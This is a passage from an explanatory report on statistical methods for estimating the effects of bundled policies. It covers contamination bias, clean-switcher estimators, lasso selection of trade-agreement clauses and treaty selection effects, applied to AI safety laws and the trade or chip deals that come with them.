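The reanalysis showed that the larger figure was a weighted sum of the schooling rule's effects in 127 combinations of state and year, 83 of which had negative weights. The positive weights summed to 7.9 and the negative ones to −6.9, whereas an ordinary average has only positive weights that sum to 1. The figure also included the staffing rule's effects, with their own weights.

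Without the other policy variables, the estimated loss fell to about $0.02 million and was not distinguishable from zero. The weights on the schooling rule's effects were also much less extreme, at 1.8 and −0.8. The largest possible bias was 4.2 × B with the schooling rule alone and 20.7 × B, almost five times as large, with the other policies included as controls.

This ranking compares worst-case bias, and the actual bias could be smaller in the longer regression. It also assumes the same limit B for every treatment. A researcher who thinks one rule could matter much more than the other would have to specify by how much, and the ranking might change. The reanalysis covers one secondary table in Hotz and Xiao's paper, because many of the others rely on proprietary data.

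### Comparing only clean changes

A different estimator avoids contamination by using fewer comparisons. For the effect of an AI law, it works as follows:

1. Take two consecutive years, and find the countries whose law changed between them while all their other policies stayed the same. These are the switchers.
2. For each switcher, find control countries in which no policy changed over the same two years and which began with the same policies as the switcher.
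3. Subtract the controls' average change in score from the switcher's. If the switcher repealed its law, reverse the sign.
4. Repeat this for every pair of consecutive years, and average the results, weighting each switcher by its population.

The first two steps exclude the comparison of A with B in year 2, because A's terms changed along with its law and B's terms changed too. Requiring both countries to start with the same policies guards against bias from earlier policies whose effects are still growing. Suppose one country passes a law that adds 3 points. Another has no law but signed a chip deal a year ago, and the deal's effect rises from 2 points to 6 as new data centres open. Comparing the two countries' changes gives 3 − 4 = −1, which wrongly suggests that the law did harm.

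The estimator still needs a parallel trends assumption, but only from one year to the next and only among countries that start with the same policies. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille argue that this may be easier to believe than parallel trends among all countries over the whole period.

In the six-country timetable, C switches in year 3, with D as its control because neither has the terms. E switches in year 4, with B as its control because both already have them. A is excluded because it changes both policies at once, and F because it has had its law from the start and so has no change to observe. Both comparisons give the true effect of 2 points in all three versions of the example.

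The drawback is a small sample. The six countries have ten years of AI law between them, and the estimator uses only two of those years. Each comparison is between just two countries, so there is no direct way to measure from the data how much the difference might vary by chance.

The actual jurisdictions provide no better comparisons. If the data are yearly and all the terms are combined into one variable, the European Union and Japan drop out like A, because both changed their law and their terms in 2025. California's law took effect in 2026, but its control would need to have neither a law nor terms, and none of the others qualifies. That leaves South Korea, whose terms arrived in late 2025 and whose law took effect in January 2026. Britain could serve as its control, and so could Malaysia if an unratified agreement counts as terms. If alliance membership were a separate variable, Britain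 might drop out as well, depending on when it joined Pax Silica.

Even South Korea isn't a very clean case, because its terms were only weeks old when the law took effect, while Britain's dated from May 2025. If such terms take a year or two to change what developers do, their effects would have been growing at different rates in the two countries.

The usable daycare data shrank in the same way. Only five of the 127 state-year combinations qualified as switchers, mostly because states had not changed their schooling rule during the study. The new estimate was a loss of $0.03 million, with a confidence interval from a loss of $0.82 million to a gain of $0.81 million. An additional parallel trends assumption allowed more comparisons and gave an estimated loss of $0.02 million, with an interval from a loss of $0.13 million to a gain of $0.09 million.

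That second estimate differs from the original regression's by far more than chance would explain, which is strong evidence that the rules' effects weren't the same everywhere. The original figure could still be right for the average state with a schooling rule, because the new estimate covers only the few states that changed their rule at a time the estimator could use.

Tracking more policies makes clean matches even rarer. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille would like to see statistical methods for choosing which policies to control for. Trade economists already use one, the lasso, to select among the clauses of agreements.

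### Contamination under random assignment

*Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2022) finds contamination even where a lottery assigns the treatments, so it does not arise only because governments adopt policies for their own reasons.

Their main example is Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned pupils within each school to a small class, a class with a full-time teaching aide or an ordinary class. The chance of getting each type of class differed between schools, so researchers gave every school its own intercept, which removes ordinary confounding. If small classes were the only treatment, the regression would give a sensible weighted average of their effects. With two treatments, the coefficient for small classes can also include part of the effect of having an aide.

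This happens because a pupil's chance of being in a small class depends on the school if the pupil has no aide, but is zero at every school if the pupil has one. A linear regression that adds a school term to an aide term can't represent this relationship. It gets the chances slightly wrong, and the errors make the coefficient for small classes depend partly on the effect of aides.

A regulator could run into the same problem. Suppose it randomly gave some AI developers an inspection, others extra computing time and the rest neither, with different odds for large and small companies. In a regression with an intercept for each company size, the estimated effect of inspections could then include part of the benefit of computing time.

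The weights on a treatment's own effects can't be negative when assignment is random within groups. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three remedies. The regulator could let each treatment's effect vary with company size and then average over all companies, which requires enough companies of each size under each treatment. It could estimate the effect of inspections using only the inspected companies and those that received no treatment. Or it could use a new estimator that gives each company size the same weight for both treatments, which makes their effects directly comparable.

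In Project STAR, the contamination bias was minimal. The effects varied enough between schools that they could have caused serious bias, but the variation was mostly unrelated to the contamination weights. Large contamination weights therefore indicate a risk of bias, and an analyst still has to check how large the bias is.

### Studying changes in a policy

Governments repeatedly adjust many policies, such as tax rates and minimum wages. Researchers often study what happened after a policy changed instead of comparing places with high and low levels of it. *When Do Treatment Changes Identify Causal Effects?* (Huber, 2026) sets out when the first approach is justified.

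Subtracting last year's policy from this year's can remove permanent differences between countries. If a government always allows more chip imports because it is friendly to industry, that friendliness affects the level of imports allowed every year but may not affect the change. However, the change might still depend on the previous level. A government that allowed very few chips last year has more room to raise its limit, and developers there may also respond differently when it does.

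Huber gives two sets of conditions that deal with this. The first requires each year's policy change to be unrelated to everything that came before, once background characteristics are taken into account. It allows effects to differ between countries and earlier policies to have lasting effects. The second allows policy changes to follow a pattern, but requires that earlier policies have no lasting effects on the outcome. A researcher can then use the change as an instrument, a source of variation in the policy that affects the outcome only through the policy. This recovers the policy's effect if that effect is the same for all countries with the same background characteristics.

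The result most relevant to panel regressions is that, under certain conditions, the two-way fixed effects regression gives the right answer if either parallel trends holds or the changes in policy are as good as random. This no longer holds if the policy's effect varies with its level or over time, which is also when contamination is a danger. Huber considers only one treatment, so the result doesn't separate the effect of a law from the effects of the terms that come with it.

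Different assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. When Huber estimated how cigarette sales respond to price in 46 American states from 1963 to 1992, the estimate based on price changes differed substantially from the estimates based on price levels and from the two-way fixed effects estimate.

This approach adds nothing for countries adopting their first AI law. If no country had a law last year, the change in each country's law equals its level this year. The approach could become useful once governments start to raise fines or adjust limits on chip imports. Those changes would have to be close to random, and a fine increase that follows a scandal would not be.

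### Early reactions and staggered dates

Evaluations usually assume that a policy has no effect before it starts. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluating state policies, lists this "no anticipation" condition among the common assumptions. AI developers have good reasons to act early, which can violate it. A company that learns of a coming law may hire testers months in advance, and one that learns of a chip deal may start planning larger models before any chips arrive.

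Suppose a law eventually adds 8 points to a country's score, and 3 of them appear between its announcement and the day it takes effect. An analyst who uses the last quarter before the law takes effect as the baseline will find an effect of 5 points. Using the quarter before the announcement would recover all 8, provided nothing else changed in the meantime.

When a law arrives as part of a package, something else usually changes around the same time. South Korea's law followed three agreements reached between October and December 2025. A December baseline could already include developers' preparations for the law. A September baseline would avoid some of those preparations, but the estimated effect of the law would then include the effects of all three agreements.

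Developers in control countries can react early too. If Australian developers were already preparing for a possible safety law in 2027, a comparison with Australia would understate the effect of another country's law.

Staggered adoption, in which countries adopt a policy at different times, makes it possible to separate components, but it can bias the standard regression. Country F has had its law from the start, so the regression partly uses F as a control for C and E when they adopt theirs. If F's law becomes more effective every year, F's score rises and the later laws look less effective. In the middle row of the example, if F's law adds 2 points in year 1, then 4, 6 and 8, the coefficient falls from 2.00 to 1.12, even though the law's effect in F is larger than before.

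Newer methods avoid this by comparing each group of adopters only with places that haven't adopted yet or never do. They can also estimate a separate effect for each group. Stone and colleagues note that this can matter because later adopters may learn from earlier ones.

More care is needed when two policies both have growing effects. In a supplement to their paper, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille use the example of American states that legalised medical marijuana and later recreational marijuana. To estimate the effect of the medical laws, a researcher can discard the years after a state passed a recreational law. To estimate the effect of the recreational laws, the researcher takes states that passed medical laws in the same year and compares those that have added a recreational law with those that have not. This assumes that the medical laws' effects would have changed by the same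 amount from year to year in both groups.

For an AI law that follows a trade deal, the equivalent method compares countries whose deals began on the same date. B and E no longer match, because E's terms are older, which leaves C as the only usable adopter in the timetable. South Korea and Britain don't match either. If no two countries share a date, a researcher can project a country's own trend forward in a straight line, or assume that the effects of deals of the same age grow at the same pace everywhere. Neither approach is easy to defend for new kinds of agreement. Like the earlier estimator, this method leaves out countries that adopted both policies at once.

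### Tests of earlier trends

Researchers often support the parallel trends assumption by showing that adopters and non-adopters had similar outcome trends before the policy. They usually do this with an *event study*, which estimates the difference between the two groups in each period before and after adoption. Estimates near zero before adoption suggest that the groups were comparable and that nobody reacted early.

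Stone and colleagues point out that such tests can only be suggestive, because the assumption concerns the period after the policy starts. If the sample is small or the earlier scores are noisy, a test can also easily miss a difference in trends large enough to account for the whole estimated effect. Publishing only the studies that pass can also introduce bias, because some will have passed by luck.

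The event study itself can suffer from contamination because it is a regression with several treatments, one for each length of time before or after adoption. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille credit Sun and Abraham with showing that effects at one length of exposure can enter the estimate for another. If the law's effects vary between countries, the line before adoption could look flat when trends differed, or slope when they were parallel.

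These tests use only data from before the law, so they can't detect the effect of a policy that began at the same time. This is their most serious limitation for packages. Norland and Eastmark could have had identical trends for ten years before the law, and the chip deal could still account for all 14 points, because it began in the same quarter.

It is more informative to show how the conclusion changes if the trends were not quite parallel. If, without the package, Norland's score could have risen by up to 3 points more or less than Eastmark's, the package's effect is between 11 and 17 points. If the trends could have differed by up to 15 points, even the sign of the effect is uncertain.

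### Very few adopters

Even if all these assumptions hold, a handful of adopters may reveal very little about a policy's effect. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) used simulations to measure this problem in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model*. They took the same state opioid death rates as in the simulations of overlapping policies and pretended that 1, 5, 15 or 30 randomly chosen states had adopted a single policy. The policy either had no effect or changed deaths by the equivalent of about 5, 15 or 25 percent. They created 5,000 datasets for each version and analysed them with several common regressions.

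When the policy had no effect, a sound test should have produced a false positive 5 percent of the time. The standard two-way fixed effects regression, with states weighted by population, produced one up to 67 percent of the time. Clustering standard errors by state reduced the rate to between 9 and 17 percent if at least five states had adopted the policy.

Real effects were hard to detect. With 30 adopters and the largest effect, the same regression gave a significant estimate in the right direction in at most 27 percent of datasets, after correcting for its false alarms. Counting every state equally raised this to 40 percent. For the smallest effect, no linear model exceeded 11 percent.

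An *autoregressive* model did much better. It replaces the state intercepts with the previous year's death rate and estimates how the outcome changes when the policy does. With five or more adopters, its false alarm rate was between 4 and 6 percent. With 30 adopters and the largest effect size, it detected the effect in 73 percent of datasets with population weights and 81 percent without. Griffin and colleagues recommend it over the classic regression.

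These results come from favourable conditions. The states that adopted the policy were chosen at random, there was only one policy, and its effect was the same in every state. None of these conditions holds for an AI safety law, so the autoregressive model's lead might not carry over. Griswold, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Bias and Precision in State Policy Evaluations*, have since compared estimators for policies whose effects change over time. They say most health policy evaluations ignore such changes.

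With South Korea as the only usable adopter, an AI study would match the hardest version of the simulation, except that it would have one or two control countries instead of 49 control states. For a single adopter, Stone and colleagues suggest the synthetic control method, which compares the adopter with a weighted average of several untreated places.

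## Evidence from trade agreements with non-trade clauses

South Korea's AI law is a single case, but governments have signed hundreds of trade agreements that combine tariff cuts with rules on subjects such as pollution, labour rights and data. These agreements are the best-documented packages available because researchers have coded their individual clauses and can compare them with decades of statistics on trade and other outcomes.

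Most trade agreements with non-trade clauses are preferential agreements, which lower trade barriers only among their members. Many are near copies of one another. *Deep Trade Agreements, Development Assistance and Sustainability Goals* (Francois, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) cites Allee and Elsig's finding that about a third of trade agreements copy at least 80 percent of their content word for word from another agreement.

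A small country that already plans to cut pollution can't ask for a matching clause if it has to accept a standard text, so Francois and colleagues think it unlikely that outcomes determine clauses. But clauses that governments copy together appear together in agreement after agreement, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Three hundred clauses in one regression

In *Determining which trade agreement provisions matter for trade*, Breinlich, Corradi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which clauses increase trade in goods. They used a World Bank database of 282 agreements signed between 1958 and 2017, which codes 937 provisions in 17 policy areas. To reduce overlap among the provisions, they kept only the 305 that experts had classified as essential, meaning substantive commitments and the procedures indispensable to them.

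That still left more provisions than agreements. The trade data had 316,317 observations, but country pairs in the same agreement generally share the same provisions, so extra pairs add little information about which provision matters. When Breinlich and colleagues put all 305 provisions into an ordinary regression, the estimated effect of at least one agreement exceeded a million percent.

The regression was a *gravity model*. The name comes from the tendency of trade between two countries to increase with the size of their economies and decrease with the distance between them. This version has three sets of fixed effects:

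expected exports(i,j,t) = exp[α(i,t) + γ(j,t) + η(i,j) + β₁ × clause₁(i,j,t) + … + β₃₀₅ × clause₃₀₅(i,j,t)]

Here i is the exporter, j is the importer and t is the year. Each clause variable is 1 if an agreement with that clause is in force between the two countries, and 0 otherwise. The term α(i,t) removes anything that changes the exporter's sales to all its partners in a given year, such as a good harvest. The term γ(j,t) does the same for the importer's purchases from all its partners, which might fall in a recession. The term η(i,j) removes permanent features of the pair, such as distance or a common language.

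Suppose conditions in Norland raise its exports to every partner by 10 percent, and conditions in Eastmark raise its imports from every partner by 5 percent. Exports from Norland to Eastmark should then grow by 15.5 percent (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155). If they grow by 32 percent instead, they are about 14 percent higher than expected (1.32 / 1.155 ≈ 1.14). In the model, this extra 14 percent is the effect of whatever changed specifically between these two countries, such as a new trade agreement. The average agreement in the real data also raised trade by an estimated 14 percent.

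### Choosing clauses with a penalty

To decide which clauses to keep, Breinlich and colleagues used the *lasso*, a regression that penalises every coefficient other than zero. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

misfit + λ × (φ₁|β₁| + … + φ₃₀₅|β₃₀₅|)

The misfit measures how poorly the model fits the trade data. The number λ sets the overall size of the penalty, and each φ adjusts it for one clause. If a clause doesn't improve the fit enough to outweigh its penalty, its coefficient becomes exactly zero and the clause drops out of the model. The fixed effects carry no penalty.

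The result depends heavily on λ. *Cross-validation* chooses the value that gives the best predictions. Breinlich and colleagues divided the agreements into 25 groups, left out one group at a time, and checked how well the remaining data predicted trade under the missing agreements. This procedure kept 133 clauses. Unnecessary clauses harm predictions only modestly, so cross-validation tends to keep too many. Some of the resulting estimates were implausible, including one that an agreement had raised trade by 387 percent.

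The *plug-in* method sets the penalty from statistical theory. It makes φ larger for clauses with noisier evidence, so a clause enters only if it improves the fit by much more than chance would. It kept eight clauses, which is probably too few. Once the regression includes one clause from a frequently copied group, the others add almost nothing to the fit, even if one of them is the real cause.

Suppose two clauses appear together in 49 agreements, and a fiftieth contains only one of them. If trade under the fiftieth agreement grew quickly for unrelated reasons, the lasso would probably select the clause in that agreement, even if only the other clause affected trade.

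Breinlich and colleagues designed two extensions to recover clauses lost in this way. The *bootstrap lasso* makes use of the fact that the choice between similar clauses can depend on a few agreements:

1. Create a new dataset by drawing agreements at random from the original, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Draw country pairs without an agreement in the same way.
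2. Run the plug-in lasso on the new dataset and record which clauses it keeps.
3. Estimate the effects of those clauses again without the penalty, because the penalty shrinks them.
4. Do this 250 times, and keep every clause that the lasso selected in at least 5 percent of the rounds, or 1 percent for a longer list.

The fiftieth agreement in the example would be missing from more than a third of these datasets, and without it nothing in the data would lead the lasso to select the wrong clause over the right one.

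The *iceberg lasso* treats each of the eight clauses as the possible tip of a larger group:

1. Take one of the eight clauses and look only at country pairs with an agreement in force.
2. Use a lasso to predict where that clause is present from the clauses that the plug-in method left out.
3. Add every clause that helps with the prediction.
4. Repeat for the other seven.

These predictions don't use trade data, so the added clauses are only candidates.

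Breinlich and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data in which only one variable affected the outcome. The hardest version had 250 observations and 80 candidate variables, and the real cause had a correlation of 0.99 with 19 of the others.

| Method | Trade provisions kept, out of 305 | Hardest simulation: how often it kept the real cause | Hardest simulation: average number of variables kept |
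|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 133 | 23% | 7.9 |
| Plug-in | 8 | 17% | 1.4 |
| Bootstrap lasso | 30 (5% cutoff) or 75 (1% cutoff) | 64% | 14.0 |
| Iceberg lasso | 42 | 80% | 15.7 |

The two extensions found the real cause far more often, but they also kept a dozen or more variables that had no effect.

The plug-in lasso usually picked the wrong variable in this simulation, but it predicted the outcome almost as accurately as a model containing only the real cause, because a near copy of the cause predicts about as well. A government considering a complete package could therefore use a forecast based on similar past packages without knowing which clause works. The forecast would become unreliable if the government removed a clause, since that clause might be the one that mattered.

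### Which clauses increased trade

Even with the 1 percent cutoff, the bootstrap lasso kept only 75 of the 305 provisions, so the other 230 had no measurable effect on trade. Rules on technical barriers to trade, such as the mutual recognition of product standards, had the largest combined effect, followed by anti-dumping and competition rules. Environmental clauses had very little effect, and labour clauses had none that the method could detect. All the estimated effects were positive, so they gave no sign that environmental or labour clauses reduced trade.

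Breinlich and colleagues note that the other 230 provisions could still have small effects. Their outcome was trade in goods, so a clause that increased trade in services might appear ineffective. The database covers only the legal text of the agreements, so it doesn't show whether a clause failed or was never implemented.

Breinlich and colleagues also warn against treating the selected provisions as a definitive list of causes. The bootstrap lasso selected one rule more often than any other, but in only 37 percent of the bootstrap rounds. That rule requires governments to show "material injury" to domestic producers in anti-dumping cases, which concern imports sold at unfairly low prices. It was associated with 42 percent more trade in the regression with the eight plug-in clauses.

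The iceberg lasso results help explain why. The anti-dumping rule has a correlation of 0.98 with a clause requiring compliance with the UN Conference on Environment and Development, so statistically the environmental clause could explain the extra trade almost as well. The anti-dumping rule is the more believable cause, but analysts judge that from knowing how trade works, not from the regression. Analysts of AI packages have much less experience to guide such a choice.

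Two of the eight plug-in clauses, both on mutual recognition, always appear together in the data, so resampling cannot separate their effects. The model also assumes that a clause changes trade by the same percentage wherever it applies and whatever else the agreement contains. If effects vary, contamination from other clauses' effects can bias the coefficients, as in the regressions that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille studied.

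### Clauses relevant to AI

In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a study for the think tank ECIPE, Sisto and van der Marel (2025) applied a gravity model to 22 types of clause they consider relevant to AI. Only one is specifically about AI. The others cover subjects such as customs duties on electronic transmissions, data protection and trade secrets. About 60 percent of the clauses are binding, and the rest are promises to cooperate or make an effort.

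For each agreement, they measured the *depth* of its binding and non-binding clauses, roughly the number of clauses rescaled from 0 to 1. Their main regressions cover trade from 2000 to 2020 in sectors where a relatively large share of European firms used AI in 2021, such as information technology and telecommunications. Deep binding clauses were associated with about 13 percent more trade in these sectors, and deep non-binding clauses with about 12 percent more. Both results are significant only at the 10 percent level.

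Because these regressions leave out sectors that use little AI, they can't show whether the clauses helped AI-intensive trade in particular or whether agreements with many such clauses increased trade of every kind. Sisto and van der Marel therefore ran another regression that included all sectors and multiplied an agreement's depth by the share of firms in each sector that use AI. They also gave every pair of countries a separate intercept for each year, which removes any change that affected all trade between the two countries equally.

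Suppose trade between Norland and Eastmark grows by 20 percent in software and 12 percent in furniture after an agreement. A general tariff cut could explain growth of 12 percent in both sectors, so only the additional 8 percentage points in software would count as evidence that the AI clauses had an effect. In the real data, trade grew more in AI-intensive sectors when agreements were deeper, and this result was statistically much stronger than the main result. But any other part of the agreement that favours software, such as easier visas for programmers, would produce the same pattern.

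Some of the study's other checks are less reassuring. When Sisto and van der Marel added a variable for an agreement's depth four years in the future, the estimated effect of current depth disappeared, but future binding depth was associated with more trade today, at the 10 percent significance level. The paper's discussion reports no such effect, although the estimate appears in its results. Since future clauses can't cause present trade, firms may have reacted early, or governments may have signed deeper agreements with partners whose trade was already growing.

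The types of clause also overlap heavily. Sisto and van der Marel detected no effect from binding or non-binding intellectual property clauses when they studied each type separately. When they included both in one regression, the binding clauses seemed to increase trade and the non-binding ones to reduce it. Such instability is common when the variables in a regression have little independent variation.

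Even a precise estimate of these effects would not measure whether AI had become safer. Trade in AI-intensive sectors can grow because systems become cheaper or easier to sell abroad, and wider use may lead to more incidents. One of the 22 types of clause restricts demands for source code, and Malaysia's agreement includes such a restriction. An agreement that scores as deeper in this study may therefore leave a safety regulator with weaker powers.

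### Whether non-trade clauses achieve their own goals

A better guide to AI packages is research on whether environmental, labour and human rights clauses improve the outcomes they target. Francois and colleagues studied agreements that developing countries signed between 1995 and 2010, using data on more than 120 countries. They compared countries whose agreements had a given type of clause with countries that had signed only agreements without it. In the earlier notation, they were trying to estimate Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), the effect of adding the clause when the trade terms are already present.

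They used *synthetic difference-in-differences*, which gives more weight to comparison countries whose outcomes moved in parallel with the signatories' before the agreement. It also favors the earlier years most useful for comparison with the later ones. It then subtracts the comparison group's weighted change from the signatories'. The method still relies on parallel trends after the agreement.

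The clauses rarely made a detectable difference. Environmental clauses enforceable through dispute settlement did not significantly improve any of 12 environmental indicators. Labour and civil rights clauses brought no significant improvement either.

Non-enforceable environmental clauses were associated with worse results on five indicators when the partner was not the European Union. Carbon dioxide emissions relative to GDP rose by the equivalent of 37 percent of the sample average, and the indicator for ozone exposure worsened by 9 percent. In EU agreements, these clauses were associated with a 5 percent improvement in the indicator for fine-particle pollution but a 16 percent rise in emissions per dollar of exports.

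Of the 87 estimates the comparisons produced, nine were significant at the 10 percent level or better, about as many as chance alone would produce if none of the clauses had any effect. Five of the nine come from the 12 estimates for non-enforceable environmental clauses outside EU agreements, which is more than chance would usually produce in one group. But some of those indicators are closely related, so the five results are not independent pieces of evidence.

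Francois and colleagues attribute the environmental damage to the economic activity that follows a trade agreement. But the comparison countries had also signed trade agreements, so this explanation holds only if the agreements with environmental clauses expanded trade more, which they may well have done. The researchers matched countries on characteristics such as income, population and total trade, but not on how far each agreement opened markets. The estimated effect of the environmental clause may therefore include the effect of more generous trade terms.

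Development aid complicates the comparison further. Countries that accepted non-enforceable environmental clauses in EU agreements received an estimated $219 million a year more in total aid, while those that accepted enforceable EU labour clauses received $93 million less. If some of the additional aid paid for cleaner power stations, the apparent effect of the environmental clauses would include the benefit of that aid. Chip exports could similarly distort the estimated effect of an AI safety law if both were part of the same package.

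The lack of significant improvements doesn't prove that the clauses were useless. Only two agreements, covering eight countries, had enforceable civil rights clauses. The estimated improvement in freedom of association under those agreements was 31 percent of the sample average, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Francois and colleagues could not estimate the effect of non-enforceable labour clauses in EU agreements, because too few countries had accepted such a clause without later accepting an enforceable one.

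### Why the studies disagree

Abman, Lundberg and Ruta (2024), as summarised by Francois and colleagues, reached a more favourable conclusion about enforceable environmental clauses. They estimated that trade agreements tend to increase deforestation in developing countries, but that these clauses may offset part of the increase. A country could therefore lose more forest under such an agreement than with no agreement, even if the clause reduced deforestation. A study of the whole agreement would then find harm and miss the clause's benefit.

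That distinction can't fully explain the disagreement, because Francois and colleagues also tried to isolate the clause's effect and found almost no change in forest area. The choice of outcome measure may matter more. Abman, Lundberg and Ruta measured the loss of forest cover, while Francois and colleagues measured the share of a country's land that is forest. Forests change slowly, so a clause could prevent a lot of clearing but barely change a country's total forest area within a few years. Researchers studying AI face a similar choice between counting new incidents and scoring a developer's overall safety.

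Hafner-Burton (2009) argued in *Forced to Be Good* that governments are more likely to comply with human rights clauses that are legally enforceable. Spilker and Böhmelt (2013) re-examined how trade agreements affect government repression and showed that selection bias may have affected her finding. If governments that already intend to reduce repression are more willing to accept a binding clause, the clause may not have caused a later improvement.

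Francois and colleagues cite this criticism as a reason for their design. They did not find an effect on civil rights, which is consistent with the criticism, but two agreements are too few to settle the dispute. Synthetic difference-in-differences also can't remove selection based on a government's plans, because those plans may not have affected past outcomes.

### Methods that could work for AI packages

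The ten recent American trade agreements on CCIA's list are far too few for a lasso regression. If Malaysia's unratified agreement is counted, the variables for trade, export-control and alliance terms also have the same value as one another in each of the six jurisdictions compared earlier, so a lasso could not separate their effects.

A gravity model could eventually help show whether chip deals increase chip exports between partners. It could not estimate the effect of a national AI law, because the law is the same whichever partner a country trades with, so the exporter-year and importer-year effects would absorb it completely. The model also needs outcomes measured for pairs of countries, which rules out most safety outcomes. One exception might be the number of warnings about AI incidents that one government sends another, which researchers could use to study alliance terms.

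The comparison between sectors is easier to adapt, because a study could similarly compare the models that a law covers with the same developer's other models. Adding an intercept for each developer in each quarter would remove the effects of chip deals and alliances if these affected both kinds of model equally.

Synthetic difference-in-differences can work with few adopters, but it benefits from a long record. Francois and colleagues required at least five years of data on each side of an agreement. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the same rule would delay a study until August 2030. It would also require scores going back to 2020, before the Foundation Model Transparency Index existed. Researchers could accept a shorter record, but they would have less evidence that the countries had been following similar trends beforehand.

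One step of the iceberg lasso measures how well other clauses predict the presence of a given clause. It doesn't need outcome data, so researchers could apply it now to AI clauses in existing databases of trade clauses. In Breinlich and colleagues' data, a handful of other provisions explained between 82 and 97 percent of the variation in each clause that the plug-in method had selected. The separate effects of AI clauses that are this predictable will be the hardest to estimate. Governments that wanted better evidence could include those clauses in some new agreements and leave them out of others.

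## Evidence from arms-control and environmental treaties

Governments are more willing to sign treaties they expect to obey, so a treaty can have an excellent compliance record without changing what anyone does. This *selection* problem, which Spilker and Böhmelt raised about human rights clauses, would also arise for an AI safety agreement. The longest arguments about it concern treaties on weapons, money and pollution.

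### Good compliance with easy treaties

By the mid-1990s, some scholars had concluded that states usually comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed that enforcement was unimportant. They imagine a school board member who goes to concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

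A treaty's *depth* is the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a government signs a treaty requiring a 10 percent tariff cut that it already planned to make, it will comply perfectly, but the treaty will have no depth.

Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries would each set a tariff of 100 percent without an agreement. Both gain if they cut tariffs together, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

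Arms control partly fits this argument. The 1979 SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, so neither side had to change its plans much. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required bigger changes, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 percent larger than announced.

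The treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they required large cuts and had little enforcement. START, for example, reduced warheads by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so the earlier arms build-up is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. That is reasonable, but the same difficulty affects their concept of depth. Measuring a treaty's depth requires estimating what states would have done without it, which is the same unobservable counterfactual needed to measure the treaty's effect.

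Poor compliance doesn't show that a treaty had no effect, either. Carbon dioxide emissions kept rising in many countries that had accepted caps under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. But as Aichele and Felbermayr point out in *The Effect of the Kyoto Protocol on Carbon Emissions*, emissions might have risen faster without the treaty.

### Article VIII of the IMF treaty

The best-known statistical dispute about selection concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as an importer buying foreign currency to pay a supplier abroad. In a 2000 study, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict such payments than non-signatories whose measured conditions were similar.

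Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the unadjusted data, signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. But much of the change came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before they signed, from 70 to 31 percent. In those four years they behaved much like countries that had already signed.

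The IMF's practice helps to explain this. Its officials first encouraged a country to remove its restrictions and urged it to sign only after it had largely done so, so signing partly certified what the country had already done. In von Stein's terms, the treaty may have *screened* countries, by admitting those that would have complied anyway, rather than *constrained* them.

Suppose 50 governments favour open markets and restrict payments in 20 percent of years, whether or not they sign. Another 50 dislike open markets and restrict payments in 80 percent of years. If only the first 50 sign, signatories will restrict payments 60 percentage points less often than non-signatories, although signing changed nothing. An analyst who could measure each government's attitude to open markets would see that signing had no effect, but nobody can measure that attitude directly.

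### Correcting for unmeasured motives

Von Stein's solution was to adapt a method developed by the economist James Heckman, which estimates the decision to join and the later behaviour together. In simplified form, the model has three rules:

- A country signs if a + (measured conditions) + u > 0.
- A signatory restricts payments if b + (measured conditions) + e > 0.
- A non-signatory restricts payments if c + (measured conditions) + v > 0.

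The terms u, e and v stand for everything unmeasured. The model assumes that u and e jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, as do u and v, and it estimates the correlation within each pair.

The estimate comes from countries that behave unexpectedly. If Norland signs when its economic conditions make signing unlikely, its u is probably high. If unexpected signatories also restrict payments less than their conditions predict, u and e must be negatively correlated. An ordinary regression would count this difference as an effect of the treaty, while the selection model attributes it to the unmeasured motives.

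Von Stein estimated correlations of −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, but only the first was clearly different from zero. With the correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had stopped doing so. The effect nearly disappeared from the second year on. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII did little to make governments keep their promises, but that the effort required to qualify kept out governments that were unlikely to comply.

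### Matching similar countries

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that fully intends to comply may be tempted to break its promise in a later crisis, and its signature may then hold it back. Compliance before signature could also be an effect of the treaty, if the government lifted its restrictions in order to qualify.

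They also found a technical fault in the selection model. It included a variable that equals 1 only in years after a country has signed, so a value of 1 perfectly predicts that the country is a signatory. With such a variable, the model has no valid estimate, although software may still report one. The model put the probability of being a signatory above 0.999999 for 1,232 observations.

Results from this type of model also depend entirely on the assumed bell-shaped distribution, unless some variable affects signing but has no direct effect on restrictions. Von Stein used several variables for this purpose, but Simmons and Hopkins object that no theory explained why those variables should not affect restrictions directly.

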